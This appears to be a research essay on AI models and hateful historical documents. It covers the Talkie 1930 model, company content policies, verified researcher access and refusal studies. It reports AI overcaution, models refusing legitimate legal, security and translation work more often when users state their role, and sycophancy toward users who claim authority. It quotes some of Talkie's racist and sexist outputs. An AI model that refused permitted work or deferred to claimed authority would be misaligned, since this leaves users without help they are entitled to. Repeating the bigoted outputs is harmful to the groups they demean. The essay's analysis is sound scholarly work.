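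Until then, automatic filtering is easier to justify for a public chat than for research. A website for schoolchildren could use the strictest model, even though it would hide many harmless passages. A historian measuring antisemitism in the Polish press couldn't do the same, because the result would depend more on the choice of AI model than on the press. The sober passage about Galicia might also get past a filter that caught the one about the tavern-keeper, since its hostility is less obvious.

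### The historians' objections to Talkie

In July 2026, Polay, Farr and Jack, three Canadian doctoral students who work on AI and historical documents, sharply criticised Talkie in *The Archive is Not a Toy*. They object first to the text Talkie was trained on, because they expect published English from before 1931 to come mostly from white, male and elite writers. Much of what other people wrote was never printed, and much of what was printed has never been digitised. Historians have spent decades recovering the lives of enslaved and Indigenous people missing from these sources, by using oral traditions or by reading colonial ledgers for information they weren't written to preserve. Talkie can't do this, and it answers confidently in the voice of the people who were published.

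Farr had raised the issue five months before the release, when Levine and Radford met her to discuss transcription and historical archives. She asked what they would include, what they would leave out and how they would acknowledge the gaps. She recalls that they showed only vague interest. The developers thanked her in the announcement for "helpful discussions".

Levine and colleagues stopped at 1930 because later works are still under copyright in the United States. They used mainly English texts because they are native speakers and need to know the documents well to check the text. They called adding other languages a high priority, partly to represent more perspectives. These limits are reasonable for a first version, but they don't explain why the developers haven't published a list of their sources, which historians need to tell whose writing an answer draws on.

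The second objection is that people who chat with Talkie may mistake one group's opinions for what everyone believed in 1930. When someone asked Talkie whether it would let a Black professor teach its child, it said no and added that Black and white people should be kept separate. In another answer it called women intellectually inferior to men. Polay and colleagues argue that a casual user has no reason to recognise such views as those of a particular group. The website encourages the mistake by presenting Talkie as a language model "from 1930", and many people have treated it as a toy. On Reddit, for example, users kept trying to get it to predict Hitler's rise.

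Polay and colleagues consider the "Show it anyway" filter inadequate. They would replace it with a warning that the answer is probably incomplete and, at best, reflects a narrow perspective on the past. This would be better than the existing message, a bare content warning that probably deters few people, because it would correct a likely misunderstanding. But the new warning would be the same for every answer, so readers wouldn't learn from it what is wrong with a particular claim about women or race.

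Polay and colleagues also criticise the developers for not training Talkie to avoid bigoted answers, as companies usually do with chatbots. By their account, the developers said that this would be putting "their thumb on the scale". They reply that the developers had already done so by choosing the training text. That is true, but it doesn't mean the developers should add a second distortion. If Talkie had learned to give modern answers about women, it would be less offensive but would misrepresent the writers of the 1920s. A better solution is to leave the model as it is for researchers and add more explanation alongside the public chat.

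The disagreement is partly about what Talkie is for. Its developers mainly want to learn about AI, such as whether a model trained on text from before computers can learn to write simple programs, or whether it could arrive at inventions patented after 1930. They also measured how surprising nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events were to Talkie, and found that surprise rose for events after the cutoff. Polay and colleagues complain that nobody outside can reproduce the work on prediction. They are right to ask for more, since greater surprise at later events doesn't show that Talkie can forecast them. But none of these experiments needs a public chat, so the developers can't use them to defend offering one.

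Polay and colleagues want the developers to release the training data and design future models with archivists and historians. The developers say they intend to work with historians.

### An experiment with 240 people

In *Time Machine Experiments* (September 2026), Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues studied how a conversation with Talkie affects people's view of the past. They were interested in the "illusion of moral decline", people's tendency to believe that earlier generations were more moral than their own. They used Talkie because a modern chatbot told to play someone from 1930 may still draw on information about later events.

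They recruited 240 people in the United States and Britain and randomly assigned 121 to Talkie and 119 to GPT-5.5, a modern model from OpenAI. A typical session took 22 minutes and went like this:

1. Participants rated how much people today, 20 years ago and 100 years ago valued being kind, honest, nice and good, on a scale from 1 to 7.
2. They learned which kind of model they had, and answered questions to confirm that they understood what it had learned from.
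3. They asked it two set questions and one of their own.
4. They predicted how it would complete four statements on moral questions, such as whether a married woman should take a paid job when her husband could support her. They had up to three attempts at each and received a score every time.
5. They talked to it freely, then gave the same ratings again.
6. They received a debriefing, which explained that the model's answers were not the researchers' views and that the study was not promoting historical attitudes.

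Some of Talkie's answers were racist. It completed a statement about interracial marriage with "unsuccessful, because differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage".

Before the conversation, both groups thought that people 100 years ago had valued kindness and honesty more than people do now. Among those who talked to Talkie, the average rating for people 100 years ago fell from 5.49 to 4.66, while the rating for people today hardly changed, so the perceived decline disappeared. In the GPT-5.5 group, the perceived decline barely changed. The difference between the two groups' changes was 0.79 points (d = 0.56), which researchers usually call a medium-sized effect.

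Participants mostly reported that their own values had stayed the same. They were more likely than the GPT-5.5 group to say that the conversation had changed how they saw the past, and several wrote about how hard life had been for women. These averages showed no sign that 22 minutes of Talkie's opinions made people more sympathetic to those views, but the researchers didn't directly measure prejudice, so they can't rule out an effect on a few participants.

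It is less clear that participants came away with a more accurate picture. After talking to a model that learned mainly from published writers, they lowered their opinion of everyone alive a century ago. Polay and colleagues worry about this kind of generalisation, and Yakura and colleagues themselves warn that Talkie doesn't represent what people in 1930 believed. The conversations were also mostly about race, women's rights and sexuality, while the ratings were about kindness and honesty. A man who opposed his wife taking a job might still have valued honesty.

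Talkie is also much less capable than GPT-5.5 and writes differently, and its users knew they were talking to a historical model. Any of these differences could have contributed to the result. Talkie's developers have released a version that has the same design but was trained on modern web text, and Yakura and colleagues suggest using it for a closer comparison.

They also took the second set of ratings only minutes after the conversation, so nobody knows whether the change lasted until the next day. Those ratings came before the debriefing, so the experiment can't show whether the debriefing helped. Everyone who used Talkie also received an explanation of it beforehand, as audiences do at a restricted film. To measure the effect of the explanation, researchers would have to let some people use Talkie without one, as visitors to a public chat might if they skipped the notice.

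## What AI companies' rules say about historical and educational requests

Talkie's developers chose not to train away their model's 1930 opinions. Companies that sell chatbots to the public train their models to avoid hateful answers, and the largest publish the rules they train them to follow. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all allow some historical and educational requests in their rules, but differ over what matters most: the user's reason for asking, the form of the answer, or whether the user already has the text.

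AI companies publish usage policies, which set out what people may do with their products, and documents such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution, which describe how the model should behave. A historian who wants a translation of the 1938 *Stürmer* article could comply with the usage policy and still get a refusal from the model.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit using its services for "terrorism or violence, including hate-based violence", and for threats and harassment. They contain no exception for history or teaching, but they probably don't need one, because a historian who translates propaganda to study it isn't using the service for violence. The policies don't mention hateful speech that falls short of violence, threats or harassment, so the Model Spec matters more for most propaganda.

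### What OpenAI lets its models quote

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that most rules in the current Model Spec, from October 2026, are still defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection. Mowshowitz found that the red lines and the order of authority had not changed. The October 2025 version had detailed rules on hate and propaganda. OpenAI's general approach to these subjects is probably much the same now, though individual rules and examples may differ.

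In the 2025 version, OpenAI gave each kind of content a level of authority and its own exceptions:

| Content | Level | What the model could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content involving minors | Root | Discuss it in non-graphic, factual terms |
| Praise or help for violent extremists | Root | Discuss them critically or factually, as in news, history or education |
| Hateful content about protected groups | Root | Refer to it or depict it, with context, for critical or educational purposes |
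| Extreme gore | System | Produce it in scientific, historical, news or artistic contexts |
| Insults aimed at individuals | User | Produce them if the user explicitly asked |

The rule in the first row was the only one with no exception for user-supplied text, but it still allowed non-graphic accounts of abuse. A model that followed it should therefore translate the short test sentence that Gemini failed to translate, in which a 15-year-old girl reports a sexual assault.

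OpenAI illustrated its rules on extremism with a user who asks for an example of propaganda that calls an ethnic group parasites, and asks why it is harmful. It gave a good answer and a bad one, both quoting the same three-word slogan about Jews. In the good answer, the model identifies the slogan as extremist propaganda, attributes it to an antisemitic leaflet from the 1930s and explains how it dehumanises people. In the bad one, the model adds only that the slogan appears in historical materials from the 1930s and was common at the time. OpenAI objected that the bad answer "reproduces propaganda without context or critical framing".

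A date and a rough source are therefore not enough. The University at Albany, which lets anyone read its boxes of Nazi propaganda without a commentary, would not meet this standard. The standard also suits the general public better than historians. The good answer doesn't name the leaflet or its publisher, so nobody could check whether the quoted words came from a real leaflet. A model trained on this example would learn to criticise quotations without giving their sources.

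Critical framing does not make new propaganda acceptable. If a user asks for a pamphlet to persuade young people to join Islamic State, the model should decline. OpenAI specified that adding a disclaimer makes no difference. The model can instead explain the techniques such pamphlets use, such as promising belonging and setting "us" against "them".

The right answer can also depend on who seems to be asking. A model asked about Islamic State should describe the group and its crimes. If the user also mentions thinking of joining, OpenAI wanted the model to warn them and suggest where to get help. In that conversation, OpenAI counted a neutral account of the stages that recruits go through as a violation, although a researcher studying radicalisation might need such an account.

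### Text the user already has

The historian has supplied the full text of the *Stürmer* article, so the model doesn't need to find anything. OpenAI's 2025 exception for supplied text covered limited requests to translate, summarise, classify or correct it. OpenAI reasoned that a translation adds little to the harm someone could do with a text they already have, and that they could get one from other tools anyway.

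The rule had some limits that matter to historians:

- The user had to paste in the text itself. The model could not use a title or a link to retrieve disallowed content.
- The model could not work out missing parts of disallowed content. If a corner of a leaflet had torn off, it could translate the rest but not suggest the lost words, which is routine work for an editor of historical documents.
- The model could not add new disallowed material, even for what looked like legitimate research.

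It isn't entirely clear that the rule, which OpenAI applied to "restricted or sensitive content", covered hateful text. The rules on hate and extremism came after a heading about sensitive content, which suggests that they were included, but the examples under that heading were erotica and gore. OpenAI illustrated the rule with a German translation of a question about buying cannabis and a spreadsheet made from a list of alumni. A Nazi editorial would have been a better test. Mowshowitz similarly complains that many of the examples added in 2026 have "overdetermined answers" and don't help with difficult cases.

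Oddly, if the rule did cover hate, the model could not quote three words of Nazi propaganda on its own initiative without criticism, but it could translate an entire Nazi article into fluent English without commentary. OpenAI's reasoning justifies this for the user, but doesn't account for other people who might receive the translation and could never have read the German text.

The rule also did not distinguish between a 1938 article and a leaflet the user had just written. A neo-Nazi could paste in such a leaflet and ask the model to fix its grammar. OpenAI left this kind of misuse mainly to measures outside the model, such as blocking particular requests and monitoring for unusual activity.

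### Why OpenAI's model doesn't ask for a reason

German research libraries ask readers to declare a purpose before giving them a Nazi newspaper. OpenAI's 2025 rules on illicit behaviour took almost the opposite approach. If a user's intention was unclear and no other rule applied, the model should normally assume good intent and comply. It should "never ask the user to clarify their intent" to decide whether to refuse.

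A user's bad purpose could still be a reason to refuse. In the examples, the model should calculate the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre if a user asks for it, but should refuse if the user wants the figure in order to obtain enough explosives.

OpenAI allowed sensitive content in educational and historical contexts, but ruled out any "good cause" exception to its policies on restricted and sensitive content. These rules are compatible if the answer itself has to show the context. On that reading, the model could show anyone a properly explained quotation, but a professor could not get new, unexplained propaganda by citing a research project. Würzburg's library, by contrast, requires readers to declare their purpose but provides no explanation of the material.

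OpenAI had a good reason not to rely on declarations of purpose. A reader at Würzburg signs one and gives the number of an identity document, whereas a chatbot user can type "for my thesis" at no risk. The rule prohibited the model from asking about purpose only as a way of deciding whether to refuse. The model could still ask in order to tailor its answer, since a translation for a museum label needs different notes from one for a doctoral student.

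The 2026 version of OpenAI's rules may give more weight to purpose. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI added a subsection on how the model should use conversations, memories and other evidence to understand what people want. A teacher who has spent a month planning lessons on Nazi Germany might no longer need to explain a request for a propaganda poster. A long record of lesson plans is harder to fake than a one-sentence explanation, but someone who has just opened an account won't have one.

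### Anthropic's judgement and Google's exceptions

Anthropic's usage policy once concentrated on advocacy. In January 2024 it prohibited using the company's products to "threaten, incite, promote, or actively encourage violence or terrorism", according to a collection of company policies by The Future of Free Speech (2024), a think tank. A historian who quotes such incitement is not inciting anyone. AI21, a smaller company in the same collection, listed hate speech as an example of illegal activity, which is a poor guide for users in the United States, where most hateful speech is legal.

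Claude's behaviour depends on the constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026. It has a short list of things that Claude must never do, including helping to make weapons capable of mass casualties. Hateful content isn't on the list, so Claude has to use judgement. Anthropic asks it to weigh the value of education and access to information against the likely harm. Anthropic also asks Claude to imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the best answer for that whole group.

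This reasoning favours translating the *Stürmer* article. Most people who paste in a German newspaper article from 1938 are probably interested in history, and the few neo-Nazis who do so could use another translation tool. A different group of people would ask for 50 slogans based on the article. Under this approach, a stated purpose can also help, even though Claude can't check it, because it makes some explanations of the request more likely.

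Google's generative AI policy prohibits hate speech and the promotion of violent extremism. The December 2024 version allows Google to make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm. Like the social adequacy clause in German criminal law, these exceptions depend on purpose. A German defendant can rely on that clause in court, but Google decides for itself when to make an exception, and its policy doesn't explain how a historian could ask for one.

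### What a museum or school can change

A museum that builds a visitor guide on an OpenAI model can't switch off the rules on hate and extremism, because those are root rules, which outrank a developer's instructions. But it can provide the context those rules require, for example by supplying its own notes on each object and telling the model to explain what happened to the people the object ridicules. A visitor who asked about an "Alligator Bait" picture would then get the curators' explanation rather than the model's own.

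The museum can also make the model stricter. OpenAI gave developers wide freedom in 2025 because it expected those whose rules were too strict to lose customers to competitors. That may be true of apps that people choose for themselves, but pupils can't switch to a competitor if their school's chatbot refuses to discuss the Holocaust.

OpenAI doesn't check most of these applications in advance. In November 2022 it stopped requiring developers to register them, and it now uses automated and manual checks to find violations. Companies that give others direct access to its models need approval, but a museum with an AI visitor guide would not.

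Schools have less freedom over age limits. OpenAI can vary its rules by age at the system level, and developers can't override those changes. Its current usage policies also prohibit exposing minors to "age-inappropriate content", such as graphic violence, and prohibit violent role-play involving minors, with no exception for history lessons. A teacher who wanted to show 15-year-olds a photograph of a lynching would have to decide whether it was age-inappropriate, whereas the Jim Crow Museum set a minimum school grade for guided tours. A chatbot that played a concentration camp guard for pupils to question might break the rule on role-play.

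Google's adjustable filters also let developers treat groups of users differently. A museum could turn off the hate speech filter in a tool for its curators and, in a guide for children, set it to block even text that scores low for hate speech. The stricter setting would be risky for a history museum because it might block a quotation in an exhibition text as readily as an insult from a visitor.

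Museums in some countries also have to comply with laws on propaganda. When local law required omissions beyond OpenAI's own limits, OpenAI's 2025 rules required the model to state in each answer what kind of information was missing and why. Such a notice would help a historian much more than the empty field that Gemini's filter returned to Tekgürler.

### A lesson on "The Poisonous Mushroom"

Ernst Hiemer, who wrote the *Stürmer* editorial in Calvin University's archive, also wrote *Der Giftpilz* ("The Poisonous Mushroom"), a children's book published in 1938. In the title story, a mother out picking mushrooms teaches her son that Jews are like the poisonous ones and can be hard to recognise. Suppose a teacher asks a chatbot for help with a lesson on how the book taught antisemitism. The companies' rules lead to these results:

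| The teacher's request | OpenAI, 2025 Model Spec | Anthropic, constitution | Google, prohibited-use policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain how the story persuades a child | Yes | Almost certainly yes | Yes, as education |
| Quote two lines | Yes, with a source and criticism | Probably yes, in whatever form suits the lesson | Probably, as an educational exception |
| Translate a page that the teacher has pasted in | Probably yes, even without criticism | Probably yes | Probably, but no separate rule for supplied text |
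| Write a new story in the same style for pupils to analyse | No, even with a disclaimer | A matter of judgement | Possibly, as an educational exception |

The companies differ most over the new story. OpenAI's refusal would do this teacher little harm, because the original book is full of suitable stories, which have the advantage of being real. It would be a bigger problem for a researcher who needed hundreds of new examples to test software that detects hate speech.

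The model could also refuse to quote the book on copyright grounds. Hiemer died in 1974, so the German text is probably still under copyright, and OpenAI has a separate root rule on respecting creators' rights. The model might refuse to reproduce a whole story from memory, but if the teacher pasted the story in, it should proceed as if the teacher had permission to use it.

None of the three sets a maximum length for a quotation, while Würzburg's library has a limit of 20 pages. OpenAI plainly allowed two lines inside an explanation, but it is unclear how much more a model may quote, up to a whole story with one critical sentence above it. OpenAI's hate rule also has no example of hateful pictures, although a young child might learn more from the book's drawings than from its text.

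### Do the models follow the rules?

OpenAI's models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec, so a refusal can come from a rule or from a model's failure to follow one. *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI's announcement of an earlier version, says the company wanted one section to cover every reason its models should refuse. Historians can use that section to judge whether a refusal was a mistake.

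GPT-5's refusal to repeat the encyclopedia article "Ethnic stereotype" appears to conflict with OpenAI's rules at the time, which allowed models to work on text that users supplied.

*SpecEval* (2025) tested more generally whether models follow their makers' published rules. It split the companies' documents into more than 100 statements about behaviour and used AI to write prompts to test each one. The companies' own models judged whether the answers complied. The test found compliance gaps of up to 20% across 16 models from six developers.

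That is a useful minimum standard, since a company's model should at least satisfy a judge model from the same company. But the two may make the same errors. A model that treats any quoted slur as hate speech could refuse a historian's request and then, as judge, rate that refusal as compliant. The overall figure also combines very different rules, including ones on tone and empathy, so it doesn't show how often models mishandle propaganda.

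A better test for historians would ask a model, in separate requests, to explain, translate, quote without comment and imitate the same *Giftpilz* passage. Historians, not models, would then check each answer against the company's rules. Nobody appears to have published such a test.

Anyone testing how a model handles historical material should first read OpenAI's current usage policies. They prohibit "unsolicited safety testing" and attempts to get round safeguards, but allow evaluation and benchmarking within limits. Counting how many of 200 old newspapers a model refuses to translate is probably benchmarking. Trying to trick it into writing a new Nazi leaflet is more likely to count as a safety test, even if a historian does it.

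### Firm lines or judgement

OpenAI argued in 2025 that written defaults make a model more predictable than having it work out each answer from broad principles. A museum needs this predictability because it has to know how its AI visitor guide will behave before visitors use it. Firm rules also make mistakes easier to identify. If a model fails to translate an article that a historian has pasted in, the historian can point to the rule on supplied text, but it is harder to show that a model has weighed education and harm incorrectly.

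No one can write a rule for every document. A ban on filling in missing words makes sense for bomb instructions but is unhelpful for a torn leaflet from 1938. OpenAI now accepts that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, though it doesn't want that judgement to replace the user's. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes from the 2026 document, OpenAI warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants".

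Mowshowitz thinks the difference between OpenAI and Anthropic has, if anything, grown. He describes OpenAI's values as rules of action, whereas Claude's constitution emphasises character and virtue. Both approaches need judgement. A model that follows OpenAI's rules still has to decide whether a quotation has enough critical framing. A written definition may not settle such questions, as Kocur found when five models disagreed about what counted as prejudice.

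A strict rule is easier to defend for new propaganda than for old. Historians rarely need a model to write a new antisemitic story, and a model could produce thousands for someone who wanted to spread them. But historians constantly need to quote and translate old propaganda, and the right amount of explanation depends on the passage's length and its readers. OpenAI could make its rules clearer by adding a complete newspaper article as a worked example, with one translation for a historian and another for a class of 15-year-olds.

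## Verified access for researchers using AI

A historian who thinks a chatbot is wrong to block a Nazi document can rephrase the request, try again or switch to another model. Waddington and de Blacquiere-Clarkson would rather let verified researchers override the block. They also want AI companies to publish their filtering criteria and review them regularly with subject experts.

They don't specify who would verify the researchers, what proof would be enough or which blocks a researcher could lift. AI companies have had to settle these questions in computer security and biology, where they already offer verified access, meaning fewer restrictions for users whose identity or institution they have checked.

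### What companies check in security and biology

In November 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5.2 is for everyone and has safeguards that block or limit its answers in risky areas. Claude Mythos 5.2 is for vetted users in cybersecurity and the life sciences. The safeguards seem to limit ordinary users only slightly. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3% on a test of scientific research tasks, and the company attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened.

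Security specialists can apply for one of three levels of access, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. An independent researcher can apply only for the lowest, which works like this:

1. The applicant shows a physical identity document issued by a government, such as a passport, and may have to take a live selfie.
2. The applicant describes the work and how Claude will help with it, then accepts the terms.
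3. Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Anyone it turns down can apply again after a week.
4. Claude then blocks less defensive work, such as analysing malicious software. Anthropic normally keeps the user's data so that it can monitor misuse, and its staff can review conversations that its software flags.

The two higher levels are for organisations that attack computer systems, with permission, to find their weaknesses. These organisations must provide evidence such as professional certificates or a redacted report of an earlier test. The middle level allows up to 75 users and the highest up to 25. Anthropic reviews applications for the highest level together with the US government.

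OpenAI has a similar programme called Daybreak, with a Blue level that individuals can apply for and a Red level for organisations. Individuals have to pass a government ID check. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that since September 2026 they have also had to log in with a passkey stored on a physical device. In OpenAI's coding app, an approved user can switch on "reduced refusals" for a request; the setting is off by default. This is the closest existing equivalent to the override that the two Leeds scholars want, but it works only within limits the company has already set. Even users with Red access get some refusals.

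In biology, OpenAI puts more weight on the institution. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires a verifiable identity and affiliation, and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. The institution must report suspected misuse within 24 hours and may use the programme only for the work described in its application, much as the Jewish Museum Berlin's permission covers only the project a reader has named. OpenAI has a practical reason to offer this access, since its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the company's standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers". OpenAI is more selective with its specialised life-science model. According to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026), access is for organisations that do legitimate research, work to improve human health and have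 strong security.

### No programme for historians

Neither company appears to offer anything similar for history or extremism research. Anthropic adjusts only its cybersecurity safeguards for approved users, so someone with permission to test a power grid's defences would have no more freedom than anyone else to translate *Der Stürmer*.

AI companies check academics' credentials when they give them free or discounted subscriptions. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* promises free access to 100,000 scientists, mathematicians and engineers. OpenAI's help page restricts the offer to faculty members and postdoctoral researchers who have published in the past three years. It lists seven eligible fields, from biology to physics, none in the humanities. Anthropic's *Claude Team plan for scientists* (2026) covers the natural sciences, mathematics, computer science, engineering "and related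 fields", which probably don't include the history of propaganda. According to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, any researcher can also apply for up to $50,000 in credits per project.

These offers make the models cheaper but don't loosen any filters. They do show that a company can check the affiliations of a very large number of academics, so logistics are unlikely to explain why the verified-access programmes leave out historians. A more likely explanation is that blocks in security and biology get in the way of large paying customers, while blocks on old newspapers mostly affect historians.

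In the nearest case from extremism research, the academics de Kock, Talat and colleagues (2025) collected 19.4 million posts for *IYKYK* from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, and Incels, a misogynist one. They offer the posts, and the models they adapted using them, to verified researchers on request.

Their results also suggest that a verified researcher could still get wrong answers after every filter was lifted, though providing examples would help. They asked Llama 3.3 to define slang from the two forums, and specialists checked the definitions. For Incels, 44.7% were correct when the model was given only the word, and 90.3% when it was also given ten posts that used it. De Kock and colleagues note that developers usually remove toxic text before training a model, which may mean it learns little of extremists' vocabulary.

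### A university login and a public regulator

German scholars can also use an AI service meant for research from Text+, a consortium that makes language and text data available to the humanities. Since October 2024, it has offered its members open-weight models, including versions of Llama and Qwen. Members log in through Academic Cloud, a shared service for universities and research institutes. Text+ initially limited its *LLM Service* to people working directly on the project, for licensing reasons, but planned to admit more. The models run on a German computing centre's own servers, which don't store the chat history.

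The login was not designed to unlock sensitive material, and Text+ doesn't promise fewer refusals. Running a model locally does avoid a commercial provider's safety filter, but the model itself may still refuse. In the Swiss court study, refusals varied so much between models that a university's choice of model could matter more to a historian than the login.

The European Union has a more formal system for a different purpose. Under Article 40 of its Digital Services Act, vetted researchers can obtain internal data from very large online platforms and search engines to study risks to society. They apply through a single portal to a national regulator, as Coimisiún na Meán's *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) explains for Ireland. Applicants must:

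- belong to a research organisation
- be independent of commercial interests
- disclose who funds the research
- show that they can keep the data secure
- show that they need the data for research into these risks, and ask for no more than the research requires
- commit to publishing the results free of charge

The detailed rules took effect on 29 October 2025. The regulator grants vetted status and can also end a researcher's access, according to *Data access for vetted researchers*, a page from the Bulgarian regulator, CRC. Researchers can request data that is already public directly from the platform through a lighter process (Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*), and they don't have to belong to a research organisation to do so.

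The EU's system has a clear advantage over the companies' programmes: the company that holds the data doesn't decide who counts as a researcher. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. That discretion is reasonable for hacking tools, but it would be less appropriate for a historian studying what Anthropic's own models refuse to discuss.

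EU vetting might help with that kind of study. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine (European Commission, *Gesetz über digitale Dienste*, 2026). The law has no category for AI services, and ChatGPT qualified because it now includes search, according to Bruns's conference notes, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026). Vetted researchers get data rather than a model with fewer refusals. But a researcher could ask OpenAI how often ChatGPT declines historical requests, if a regulator agreed that these refusals affected a fundamental right such as access to information. Nobody seems to have tried this yet, and OpenAI has four months from the designation to comply with its obligations.

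### Saying "I am a researcher" without proof

Most historians have no verified status and can only tell the model who they are. Experiments with other professions show that this can make a model more likely to refuse.

Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, tested four small models that a court could run on its own computers. They sent 1,000 harmless requests about subjects such as violence and illegal activity, each with and without an opening statement about the user. The statement "I am a defense lawyer" increased refusals in three of the four models. A claim to be legal counsel for a national supreme court generally increased them further. Two of the models refused requests more often with this polite claim than with an explicit instruction to ignore their content restrictions.

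They then used 1,652 paragraphs from real Swiss criminal judgments. The table gives the share that each model refused, first without the supreme court claim and then with it:

| Model | English | French | German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 18.8% → 69.0% | 12.5% → 23.4% | 25.6% → 28.5% |
| Apertus | 1.4% → 3.9% | 1.1% → 19.3% | 0.8% → 2.5% |
| Gemma 4 | 0.5% → 0.1% | 0.4% → 0.1% | 0.1% → 0.1% |
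| Qwen3 | 0.2% → 0.2% | 0.0% → 0.1% | 0.1% → 0.4% |

A claim of authority can therefore do a lot of harm or none, depending on the model and the language. It can also help, as it did in the earlier Swiss study when Llama 3.3, a much larger model, was told that it was working for the court. The difference could come from the model's size, or it could arise because one statement described the user and the other described the model's job.

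*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in 2,390 requests from a competition in which students defended computer networks against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate. The models refused 21.8% of those in which a student mentioned being authorised (for example, "I'm on the blue team"), compared with 11.6% of the others.

Students may have mentioned their authorisation mainly when asking for something that sounded dangerous, which would explain part of the gap. To check this, Campbell and colleagues resent the same tasks without the claims, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Some of that fall could be chance, since a refused request sometimes succeeds on a second attempt. The three models date from 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones.

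A user's stated role can affect how readily a model agrees with them, as well as how often it refuses. *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (2024) found that the identity a user claimed changed how often ChatGPT refused political requests. Other studies, cited in *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), found that models can become more sycophantic when a user's role suggests authority. A model might be less likely to correct a professor who misdates a leaflet than a student who makes the same mistake.

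These results suggest that a verified-access programme shouldn't rely on researchers announcing their status in the conversation, although none of the studies tested a case where someone claimed to be a historian or a teacher and asked about Nazi propaganda. Some people also falsely claim a historical purpose, so a company can't just train its models to believe every such claim. An account setting is safer because the user can't fake it by typing a sentence, but the company would still have to train the model to act on it.

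### Readers without a university

A university affiliation is easy to check, but many people with good reasons to read harmful historical material don't have one. Someone whose grandparent was denounced by name in *Der Stürmer* may have a better reason to read the article than most professors do. Independent scholars, retired teachers and local historians would also fail an eligibility test like the one for OpenAI's free subscriptions.

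Companies could avoid some of this by accepting other evidence. Anthropic already admits independent security researchers based on an identity document and a description of their work. A historian could describe a family history or a book in progress. Jihadology accepts this kind of evidence from people without an institutional email address, but one person reads all their requests. A company with millions of users would need many more reviewers, or would have to use a model to assess the explanations.

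Pupils are harder to include. OpenAI requires individual applicants to Daybreak to be at least 18, and a company is unlikely to set a lower age for access to Nazi propaganda. A teacher could use verified access to prepare a translation for the class, but pupils doing their own research could use only the ordinary model.

Libraries and archives could help by applying for access as institutions. Under the security programme, an approved firm can use Claude on a customer's behalf if its staff review the results and the customer never prompts the model. An archive could offer translations on similar terms. A reader would bring in a document, and an archivist would run the model, check the translation and add a note on where the text came from. The reader would need no credential and would get an explanation from someone who knows the collection. The staff time required would probably limit the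 service to short documents.

### What the company learns about the reader

Librarians have long treated what people read as confidential, and Lankes counts privacy among the profession's basic beliefs. Verified access weakens that protection because it connects a real name to a record of sensitive requests.

Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* explains that another company, Persona, holds the applicant's ID and selfie. Anthropic can look at them when it needs to, for example to review an appeal, but doesn't use them to train models. It may have to disclose them in response to a valid legal demand. Anthropic accepts passports and driving licences but not student or library cards, so a student can't prove membership of a university without also handing over a government document.

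The form at Würzburg's library also asks for an identity document, but it records only which item a reader wanted. An AI company's records can include every question the reader asked about the item, along with unfinished drafts and mistaken ideas. Mythos models come with 30 days of data retention by default. A scholar of jihadist propaganda in a country with broad terrorism laws might reasonably prefer to be refused help than to have a company keep such records.

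AI companies could verify researchers without collecting so much information about them. A university could confirm that a user is a member without giving the AI company a name, and identify the person only if there was evidence of serious misuse. Anthropic is preparing a system that runs automated safety checks on conversations stored on the customer's own infrastructure. In both arrangements, the university would hold the sensitive records. This would suit researchers who trust their university more than an AI company, but it wouldn't help those who aren't affiliated with a university.

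### Checking people who want public material

Verification makes most sense when it gives researchers access to something dangerous that is hard to get elsewhere. Advanced help with hacking may qualify, but the 1938 *Stürmer* article does not, since the prosecutors' partial translation is on an open website. Requiring a passport check before a chatbot translates the article would inconvenience historians and protect almost nobody.

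If an override is meant to save researchers time and not to keep the text secret, as its supporters could argue, that is a reason to stop blocking the text for everyone. A historian with 500 pages to transcribe gains a lot if the tool stops failing on every tenth page. Clarivate, which sells research databases to libraries, adjusted the filters for everyone after they blocked scholarly searches in AI search tools it had launched in May 2024. It reports that searches on genocide and civil rights history now return results, while requests for instructions on building weapons remain blocked. Clarivate describes these as early results and gives no error rates, but its experience shows that a company can fix many mistaken blocks without investigating its users.

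Verified access is easier to justify for a few specialised tasks. One is translating a terrorist manual that mixes political argument with practical instructions. Another is writing hundreds of new hateful messages to test detection software, which OpenAI's 2025 rules didn't allow even for a professor. Few people need such help, and many of them work at institutions that already review the ethics of their research. A programme modelled on OpenAI's biology access would be a reasonable start for them. Each approval would cover a named project, and a university would be responsible for reporting misuse.

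## Where a model differs from an archive

A reader at Würzburg's library can ask for the 1938 issue of *Der Stürmer*. A chatbot's user can also ask the model to write a new one. Some library and museum controls still make sense when a model translates or explains the old issue, but nobody designed them for a machine that could write new ones.

### Nine cases side by side

The first five rows cover institutions and the last four cover AI.

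| Case | What the control covers | Who decides | What they check | Context attached | Evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locked books in German libraries | Reading, lending and copying | Each library, within criminal law | Identity and a signed purpose | Usually none | Librarians' experience |
| Restricted Nazi films | Screenings | The foundation that owns the rights | That an expert introduces the film | Introduction and discussion | Anecdotes about audiences |
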